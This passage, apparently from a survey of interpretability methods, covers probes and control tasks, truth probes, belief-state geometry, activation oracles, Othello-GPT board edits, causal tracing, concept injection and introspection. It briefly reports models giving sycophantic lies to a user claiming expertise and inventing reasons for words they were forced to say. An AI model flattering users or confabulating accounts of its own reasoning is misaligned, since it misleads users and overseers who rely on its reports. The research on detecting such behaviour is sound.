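The standard check for memorisation comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it the same throughout. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which tag goes with which word. A probe's selectivity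 is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network is barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, and it could have achieved much of that accuracy by memorising.

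*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but the scores need careful interpretation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that a table of the words in the training data could solve the control task without learning any weights. The task therefore also measures how easily a probe can identify the current word, which depends on the model. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on the real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone, and suggests running the control task on an untrained model too.

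### Probes for truth

A control task with random labels can't detect a probe that has learned something real but different from what the researcher intended. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed this for two kinds of belief probe, using LLaMA 30B.

One kind of probe is trained on labelled statements about several topics and then tested on a new topic. When the new topic was scientific facts, these probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%. The probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in sentences without a negation. For example, a probe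 that detected whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would get "The earth orbits the sun" right and its negation wrong.

The other method, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a sentence and its negation, minimising the loss (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² so that their probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1 without both being near ½. But a probe can achieve a low loss just by detecting the word "not". If it gives every plain sentence 0.97 and every negated one 0.03, the loss is only 0.0009, although about half of its verdicts are wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this in two of the three layers they tested, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

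Stricter tests of coherence wouldn't rule out a probe that tracks popular opinion. For any property, such as being commonly believed, the probability that a sentence is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, is 1.

Later work suggests that negation is less of a problem in some models and layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. From layer 4, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on new ones. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. By the middle layers, it handled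 both kinds well. However, the choice of layer can't fully explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negation, because they used late layers.

Other kinds of transfer still fail. Poulis and colleagues gave the model statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57. The model's internal state contained some information about correctness, but training on the simpler task did not reveal its direction. Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact changed the direction almost completely. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transfer between tests of factual recall but generally not to other tasks.

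Models may still have a general signal for truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five types of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. A probe trained on one type worked on the others but performed close to chance on sycophantic lies, where the model had dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the data, including the lies, did well on everything, so there was a shared direction that the probes trained on narrower data had missed. The model may not rely on that direction, however, since pushing activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse.

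### Beliefs about a hidden process

Probes can also test whether a model keeps track of what has happened so far. The clearest evidence comes from transformers trained on artificial sequences generated by a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens. An ideal observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can maintain a probability for each hidden state. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

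Let η be the observer's current belief, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting token x. After seeing x, the observer's new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through gives each of the three positions a probability of ⅓. If the first token they see is a 0, it may be the fixed 0 (⅓) or a random bit that came up 0 (⅓ × ½ = ⅙). Dividing each by their total of ½ gives a probability of ⅔ that the fixed 1 comes next and ⅓ that the fixed 0 does.

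After an observer has seen 01, the random bit must come next. After 10, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely. In both cases the observer should give the next token a 50% chance of being 0, but should make different predictions about the tokens after it. Like the agent that had to tell one red light from two, the observer must track this difference before it affects any choice.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states, then used linear regression to predict an ideal observer's beliefs about those states from the transformer's activations. Plotted in a triangle, the ideal beliefs form a fractal, which the regression recovered. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but it collapsed when they shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

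They also trained a transformer on a process with 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between the next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next token. It had computed a useful summary of the past, though this wasn't its only record, since it could still look back at every earlier token.

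#### Untrained networks and recent tokens

A good fit to the ideal beliefs doesn't always mean that training produced them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), small transformers learned to predict sequences from three processes with four hidden states each, and a probe explained between 78% and 93% of the variation in the ideal beliefs. But a probe on an untrained transformer with random weights did about as well. A probe that received only the last four tokens and no activations did about as well on one process and considerably better on the other two.

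A network with random weights still mixes its recent inputs into its activations, and a probe can often recover them. If those inputs nearly determine the answer, the probe can do the rest of the calculation. In Shai and colleagues' experiment, the fractal emerged gradually and the error fell during training, which is better evidence that the transformer learned to track beliefs than a successful probe alone.

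#### Larger models and more natural text

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) looked for similar structure in a more complicated setting by merging five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. A network would need 242 dimensions to track every combination of hidden states, but only 10 to track the processes separately. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for most of the variation in the activations fell to about 10.

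*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Llama 3.2 1B, a model trained on ordinary text. The model was given long lists of random numbers and had to infer their average. Probes picked out the right average from nine options with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. When the average suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the model's predictions soon centred on 700 but stayed too spread out for about 300 tokens. A probe that separated two neighbouring averages didn't work for distant ones, because the representations lie along a curve.

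In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid an artificial process in readable text. While a language model wrote, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, moving between them as if around a ring and staying with each for about 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A probe of the transformer's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text had been produced. The probe's fit to that observer's beliefs had an R² of 0.49.

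Much of this came from recognising the style of the current passage. A control transformer, trained on text in which the process jumped between the eight directions in no particular order, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference to knowledge of the ring. Before the first switch, when knowing the ring can't help, the two transformers did equally well.

Jerpelea also found that the average activations for the eight directions formed a ring in the right order, but recognised that this could be an artefact, because activations just after a switch might still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour on the ring. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the obvious ring disappeared, but a more sensitive test still ranked the true order first out of 2,520 possible orders.

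Nobody has yet shown that large models track the hidden causes of ordinary text in this way. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B and found 13 candidate structures, a few of which passed a test of whether they carry extra predictive information. The paper presents these results as preliminary evidence.

### An unwritten login state

A small, informal experiment from 2026 shows how several of these checks can work together. It gave Qwen2.5-1.5B transcripts of about 4,000 simulated website sessions. The site lets users make changes only after logging in, locks the account after three failed attempts, and resets the count when a user logs out. A session is always in one of six states, such as "logged in", "two failures" or "locked". The transcripts never name the state, so a reader must infer it from the events.

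A probe identified the state 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that saw only the text. The same events can lead to different states depending on their order, as with logging in and logging out. In those cases, the probe reached 80.8%, while no method that ignores order can exceed 60.4%. A probe on an untrained network did much worse. The activations therefore seem to reflect the order of events as well as which events occurred.

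The probe failed at counting. In the cases where only order mattered, it distinguished two failures from a locked account just 50.8% of the time, although the rules allow another login attempt in the first case and forbid it in the second. To test whether the model had stored the wrong count or the probe was guessing, the experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the model had stored a definite but mistaken state, both probes should have found it. The two new probes agreed on only 34% of the original probe's errors. The original probe was probably guessing, even though it gave these wrong answers with 79% to 93% confidence.

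The experimenters concluded that the model didn't store the count. They may be right, but the count could also be stored in a form that a linear probe can't read. The failed attempts are still in the transcript, so the model might count them only when it has to answer a question about them. The experimenters tested one small model with one set of rules, and they didn't alter the activations to see whether the model used them.

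### Decodable but unused

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys shares. A probe can likewise extract accurate information that has no effect on what the model does.

This can happen even when the model does use the information, because the probe may not read it from where the model does. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) re-examined the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on the fractal process. An ordinary regression probe predicted the beliefs almost perfectly, but altering the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output. A probe trained with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, had about 40 times the squared error,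 but altering the activations along its directions changed the output mostly as it should.

The reason is in the formula for the weights. Divide the activations into uncorrelated directions. The weight a probe gives to each is

w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the target, v is how much the activations vary along it, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has v = 4 and c = 2, and another barely varies, with v = 0.0001 and c = 0.001. With no penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01. In the transformer, a single direction with almost no variation accounted for 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

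Testing on held-out data didn't expose the problem, because the ordinary probe was more accurate there too. Emneby and colleagues had to alter the activations to find out which penalty worked best. Their results support the claim that the transformer represents beliefs, since the ridge probe found directions that the transformer uses. But they also show that the most accurate probe can be the worst at locating those beliefs.

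### Describing activations in words

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, whereas an activation oracle is a language model that can answer many questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the researcher inserts recorded activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and adds a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" A related design, the natural language autoencoder, has one component that describes activations in words and another that tries to reconstruct the activations from the description.

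These tools may describe the input instead of what the model knows. An oracle that reports that a model is thinking about Paris may only have worked out that the prompt mentioned Paris. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by training a model to reconstruct the input text from a single activation and then answering questions from the reconstruction. This approach did as well as one existing description method on half of the tasks, and the input text partly explained that method's results on the rest. A better test is to ask about information that isn't in the input, such as the secret words that Cywiński and colleagues trained into models.

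Oracles can also make things up or answer vaguely. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists these among oracles' main faults and reports that better training improved their abilities only marginally. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on activations from models with secret words can leave it unable to read particular concepts. Oracles also give no measure of confidence with their answers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) recommend that researchers have the oracle score each possible answer if the possible answers can be listed, and otherwise sample twenty answers and check how often the samples agree.

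The wording of the question can decide the result. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, which would leave the car at home. Jo then gave an oracle activations from 16 of these runs, recorded as the model was stating its answer:

| Question to the oracle | Correct readings |
|---|---|
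| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The activations were the same each time, so a researcher who tried only the first question might have concluded that they didn't contain the answer. The last question makes guessing easier, but guessing doesn't explain its success, because the oracle output "drive" 19 times out of 23 on activations from unrelated text. Researchers should therefore test each wording on cases where they already know the answer, and on unrelated activations to find the oracle's default answer.

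### Commitment before the answer

Jo also used the oracle to test whether the model had settled on walking before it said so. Just before the model stated its answer, the oracle read "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, but these included 5 of the 6 runs in which the model went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning sometimes overrides it. With so few runs, the oracle may instead have been responding to a discussion of short distances, not to a decision. Trained probes give stronger results. In 2026 work that Jo cites, Cox and others could usually predict a model's final answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning.

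Such results depend on what counts as commitment. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define it without a probe, using the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. At each point in a response, they calculate δ = log P(yes) − log P(no). The model counts as committed once δ is at least 2 in favour of its eventual answer (a probability of 88%) and stays on that side until the answer appears.

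Qwen3-4B had to write a few lines of working about simple sums before giving a verdict. On average, it committed to a verdict 17 to 31 tokens before giving it, depending on the version of the task. It committed early to some wrong answers, so δ measures which answer the model is going to give, not which answer is correct. Probes recovered δ accurately from the activations, but did worse when the wording of the task changed.

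A model can commit early in this sense without making a private decision. Once it has written that a sum is 48, a careful reader of the transcript could also predict whether it will call the sum even. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off longer reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The probability of the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. This happened after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, although the models often went on to question or recheck the answer. These figures exclude problems that the models could solve without reasoning.

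To test whether the reasoning after the jump mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same 95% of the time when they changed numbers after the jump, but only 61% of the time when they kept just the reasoning up to the jump and changed numbers there. They also trained probes to recognise from the activations when a model had reached its final answer. The probes worked on types of problem that weren't in their training data, and stopping the models when the probes detected a final answer shortened their reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

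A probe could be less useful for a chat model that says it has thought of a number. The probe might show that the activations favour seven, but it couldn't distinguish the runs that will end in seven from those that won't, because runs with the same transcript have the same activations.

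## What changing the internal state can show

To find out whether the agent in the corridor uses a colour that a probe can read from its internal state, a researcher has to change that colour in the state. If a stored item guides behaviour, changing it should change the behaviour predictably and leave anything that doesn't depend on the item the same. The second condition matters because almost any damage to a network changes what it does. If the agent walks into a wall after the change, the researcher has probably just damaged the network.

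### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose the agent's internal state halfway along the corridor is (2, 1, 4) on red runs and (−2, −1, −4) on green runs. At the fork, the network doubles the first number, adds the second and ignores the third. The agent turns left if the total is above zero and right if it is below. A probe could read the colour perfectly from any one of the three numbers.

Ablation removes part of the state, usually by setting it to zero or to its average across many runs. Activation patching copies part of the state from one run into another. Steering pushes the state some distance in a chosen direction. On a red run, they have these effects:

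| Change | State afterwards | Total | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 4) | 5 | Left |
| Ablate the first number | (0, 1, 4) | 1 | Left |
| Patch in the first number from a green run | (−2, 1, 4) | −3 | Right |
| Patch in the second number from a green run | (2, −1, 4) | 3 | Left |
| Patch in the third number from a green run | (2, 1, −4) | 5 | Left |
| Steer by subtracting 3 from the first number | (−1, 1, 4) | −1 | Right |

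Patching the third number does nothing, so the agent doesn't use it, even though a probe that read it would always be right. Ablating the first number doesn't change the turn either, but only because the second number is enough on its own to send the agent left. A researcher who tried only ablation might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the first number. Patching is the harder test here because it replaces evidence for red with evidence for green. Recording the total as well as the turn also helps, since the total shows that the second number contributes something. With language models, researchers do this by measuring the probabilities of possible answers.

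### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind used Othello-GPT, the small model that Yetman cites as evidence against lookup. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The model receives only the list of squares played so far. The current board can be worked out from that list, but the list doesn't show it directly, and a disc may have changed colour several times since a player placed it.

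Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves without telling it the rules. They then trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict from its internal state whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network.

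To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues chose one square and adjusted the activations until the probe read a different colour there. They compared the model's new predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, measured against the same edited boards.

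In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more convincing because the model can't have memorised which moves go with a board that never occurred in training.

Linear probes had got more than 20% of squares wrong, and a more powerful probe might compute the board rather than read it from the model's internal state, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises about this experiment. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by changing the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes were then right about up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for black and white.

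Nanda and colleagues also simplified the edit. They flipped a disc by adding one fixed direction to the activations at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

Some of the probes' accuracy comes from empty squares, which can be identified without tracking flipped discs. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with predictions that assume no disc ever changes colour, and concludes that the case for an internal board is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels. But the edits are better evidence than any level of accuracy, because they show that Othello-GPT represents the board in its activations and uses it to choose moves.

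### A board made from many small rules

How the model works out the board is a separate question. A person would update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as there are moves to do this, but a game can last 60 moves and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

OthelloGPT seems to use many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron, a single unit of the network, that earlier researchers had identified. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The neuron covers only these squares, whereas someone who understood Othello would apply the same reasoning anywhere on the board.

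Singh and colleagues found that simple rules about the board explained at least 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. For each square, they then chose two patterns of discs that would make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They ablated the neurons that respond to the first pattern and used the second as a control. For squares outside the centre of the board, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of positions where the first pattern made it legal, but in only 8% of positions where the second did.

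The damage was therefore fairly specific to the rule, but it was incomplete, and Singh and colleagues infer that they are missing other mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of one. From about the middle of the game, the right moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does, perhaps because simpler cues are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to have more than one way to reach the same answer.

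The local rules are consistent with the internal board, although people sometimes present them as a refutation of it. The rules explain how the model computes the board, and the edits show what the model does with it. The rules do undermine the idea that the model has learned Othello in the compact form a person would use to explain it.

Researchers still disagree about how far the result extends. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. The models learned similar features of the board, which Yuan and Søgaard regard as considerably stronger evidence than the earlier work. However, the models could have learned these features without using them.

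In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) find that the original model largely follows the rules, although the probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% near the end of a game. They also describe a finding by Vafa and others that a version trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. This version also produces mostly invalid games if a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the two openings need only one state, but this model seems to use a separate state for each. Someone who saw only ordinary games would probably miss this.

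The most sceptical results come from chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models, the best of which made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games. Each model then played an opponent that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Against the models trained on ten million random games, the opponent provoked an illegal move at least 97% of the time.

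A second opponent tried to maximise the errors in the board that a probe decoded from the model. When it provoked an illegal move from a model trained on one of the larger datasets, the move was usually illegal on the decoded board too (in at least 80% of cases), so the information needed to rule it out was present in the model. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of their models. That may go too far, because their probes read only the last layer, and an earlier copy of the board could already have shaped the move by then. Still, the result is a clear reason not to assume that every decodable board affects a model's moves as Othello-GPT's does.

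### Tracing and editing a fact

Even in Othello-GPT, the board is represented across several layers. When Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at a single layer, the next layer could restore the original, since it still had access to unedited information about the moves. They got the best results by editing five layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper, on which several layers build up the board while others are already using it.

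A board lasts for one game, while a fact from training stays in the weights, so it might seem more likely to have a fixed address. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for one in GPT-2 XL with a form of activation patching called causal tracing:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its activations.
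2. The model reads the sentence again, but the researchers add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. They repeat the noisy run, this time restoring the saved activations at one layer and one token. The more the probability recovers, the greater the effect of that state.

Suppose the probability of the right answer is 80% without noise, 10% with noise, and 45% with noise once one state is restored. Restoring that state then has an effect of 35 percentage points. Across about a thousand facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average, and restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues proposed that weights in these middle layers store facts about the subject. They then changed the weights of one such layer so that, for instance,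 the model would place the Space Needle in Paris.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no relationship between the size of a fact's tracing effect in a layer and how well editing that layer changes the fact. Successful edits had seemed to confirm that tracing finds where a fact is stored, but if it does, edits should work best in the layers where that fact has the largest tracing effect. Some layers were better to edit than others, but the tracing result for a particular fact barely helped predict which. Tracing helped somewhat only when the editing task was made to resemble the tracing procedure, and even then the choice of layer predicted the success of an edit far better.

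This makes sense if the answer passes through many stages. Editing any of them could change the answer, so a successful edit shows where the answer can be controlled but not necessarily where the fact is stored. Tracing also leaves the storage location uncertain, because it restores activations. An activation that brings back "Seattle" may contain a fact that the model retrieved from the weights of earlier layers.

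Neither tracing nor editing provides enough support for the claim that a fact is stored in one place. If it were, an edit there should change the model's answers, inferences and advice together. If an edited model says that the Space Needle is in Paris but still recommends it to visitors in Seattle, the edit has changed one route to the fact and left another. The fact may be spread over many weights, or the model may have several copies of it. Tracing's failure to predict where edits will work doesn't show which explanation is right.

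### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

Researchers can also alter a model's earlier state and then ask the model about it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used concept injection to do this in Anthropic's Claude models. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then injected the concept by adding this pattern to the model's activations in another conversation.

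In the first experiment, the researchers told the model that they might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they weren't simply making it more likely to say yes. These results are mainly evidence about the model's present state, though, because the injection continued while the model answered.

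Another experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier internal state to judge what it meant to say. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the forced reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. Injecting it after the forced reply had no similar effect.

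The conversation's text was the same with and without the injection, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on rereading the text. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word in the transcript with what it had been about to say. The result gives some support to the idea that a model can consult an earlier intention.

The experiment gives much less support to trusting what the model reports. The model had never chosen "bread", yet its report described the word as its own choice and gave a made-up reason why it had come to mind. Shkolnikov found something similar when models explained choices that had been made for them at random.

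### A concept that exists only in the cache

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) isolated the role of stored state more strictly. They injected a concept into an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, only while it was building its key-value cache for the first exchange of a conversation. The text of that exchange was fixed in advance. They then stopped the injection, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that it would answer "yes".

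With no other help, the probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%, so a test using only the first prompt would have shown almost no effect.

The model also retained information about which concept it was. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read its answer from a late layer. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of information, and the best prompt gave 1.66 bits. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

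The transcript never contained the concept, and the injection had stopped before the question, so only the cache can have carried it. This is direct evidence that cached state can hold information absent from the transcript and that a later answer can depend on that information.

In ordinary use, however, the transcript determines the cache. In a post about the study, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues call transformers "stateful within a conversation", but note that a provider can recompute the cache instead of keeping it. Recomputing it from the text alone in this study would remove the injected concept. DeLise and Cromelin's secret code likewise survived in the cache after they removed the text that would have reproduced it. Both experiments show what a cache can carry when experimenters make it differ from what the transcript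 would produce. Neither shows that a chat model has somewhere private to store a number it says it has thought of.

#### Noticing something odd

The 39.9% figure is also weaker evidence of introspection than of storage. Injection barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But injection shifted the answers to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. The effect of the explanatory document also varied between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, adding it cut detection accuracy from 75% to 38%.

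A model's reports may depend as much on its training as on its internal state. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Macar and others raised a Gemma model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% by ablating directions associated with refusing requests, but false positives also rose from zero to 7.3%.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model may detect that something is odd without detecting that anyone has altered its internal state. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When they added the option of a manipulated prompt, it performed close to chance. Gemma 3 27B couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference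 apart either.

They also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did about as well as the models. When the labels no longer matched anything meaningful in the text, the models' accuracy fell close to that of always giving the most common label. The apparent self-reports in those experiments could therefore have come entirely from the input.

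This is a strong objection to the claim that models inspect their own thoughts, but a weaker one to the claim about memory. A model that mistakes an altered cache for a strange prompt is still responding to the altered cache, and in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment the prompt was the same with and without the injection.

### How an intervention can mislead

The agent never reaches the patched state (−2, 1, 4) on its own in the corridor, because the first number comes from a green run and the second from a red one. A network may respond to such a state in ways that reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. Suppose the third number normally stays between −5 and 5, where the network ignores it, but any value above 10 makes the agent turn right. Steering that number up to 20 would change the turn, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent normally uses it.

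Injected concepts carry this risk because models never encounter them in training. Using states from real runs and keeping changes small both reduce the risk, but neither removes it. Unnatural states are not always misleading, as the edits to unreachable Othello boards show.

Backup routes cause the opposite mistake. An intervention can change the right item and still have no effect because a second copy produces the same behaviour, as when the researcher ablated the first number in the corridor. In Othello-GPT, the later layers can repair an edit before it reaches the output. Researchers can change every copy they know about at once, but if that has no effect, there may still be a copy they haven't found.

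A more general problem is how researchers match a network's states to the items they claim to have changed. Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm's variables can be mapped to the network's states so that changing a variable through the mapping always has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. This definition is too easy to satisfy if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a mapping then exists between any network and any algorithm.

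Sutter and colleagues assume, among other things, that different inputs leave the network in different states, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved is almost always true of language models. The mapping can then use each state as a label for the whole input and calculate the algorithm's variable from it. When a researcher changes the variable, the mapping selects another state that produces the required output. The intervention works perfectly, even though the mapping has done the computation. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which can't work out who received something in a sentence. Their mappings still achieved 100% accuracy on a test of whether the models implement a method for doing so.

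Researchers therefore have to limit the mapping before they start. Nanda and colleagues' edits are persuasive partly because adding one fixed direction for each square restricts the mapping so tightly. But too strict a limit can hide information that the model contains. Linear probes for black and white had missed most of the model's information about the colours of the discs, and finding it required different labels. As with probes, running the whole procedure on an untrained network is a useful check.

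## Studies that compare performance and internal state in the same model

A model can perform well on a task without the information a researcher is looking for, or perform badly despite having it. To find out which has happened, researchers have to measure performance and internal state in the same model, and the two measurements often disagree.

### A fork with hidden controls

Yamin and colleagues tested their theorem about memory in ForkWorld, a small T-shaped grid. The agent walks along a corridor to a fork and must then reach the upper or lower end, depending on its instructions. It can't tell from the corridor whether the controls for up and down are normal or swapped, so it has to press one of the buttons and see which way it moves. If it goes the wrong way, it can return to the fork and press the other. The detour reduces the total reward only slightly, since each step subtracts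 0.01 and reaching the correct end adds 1.

Yamin and colleagues trained each kind of agent eight times. They also trained probes to tell normal controls from swapped ones using the agent's internal state at the fork:

| Agent | Success | Probe on first visit | Probe on later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 48% | 50% |
| Receives its last three observations and the actions between them | 88% | 48% | 97% |
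| Recurrent, receives its position | 75% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent, receives its position and last action | 78% | 48% | 100% |
| No memory, but receives the hidden condition | 100% | – | – |
| Recurrent, and receives the hidden condition | 78% | – | – |

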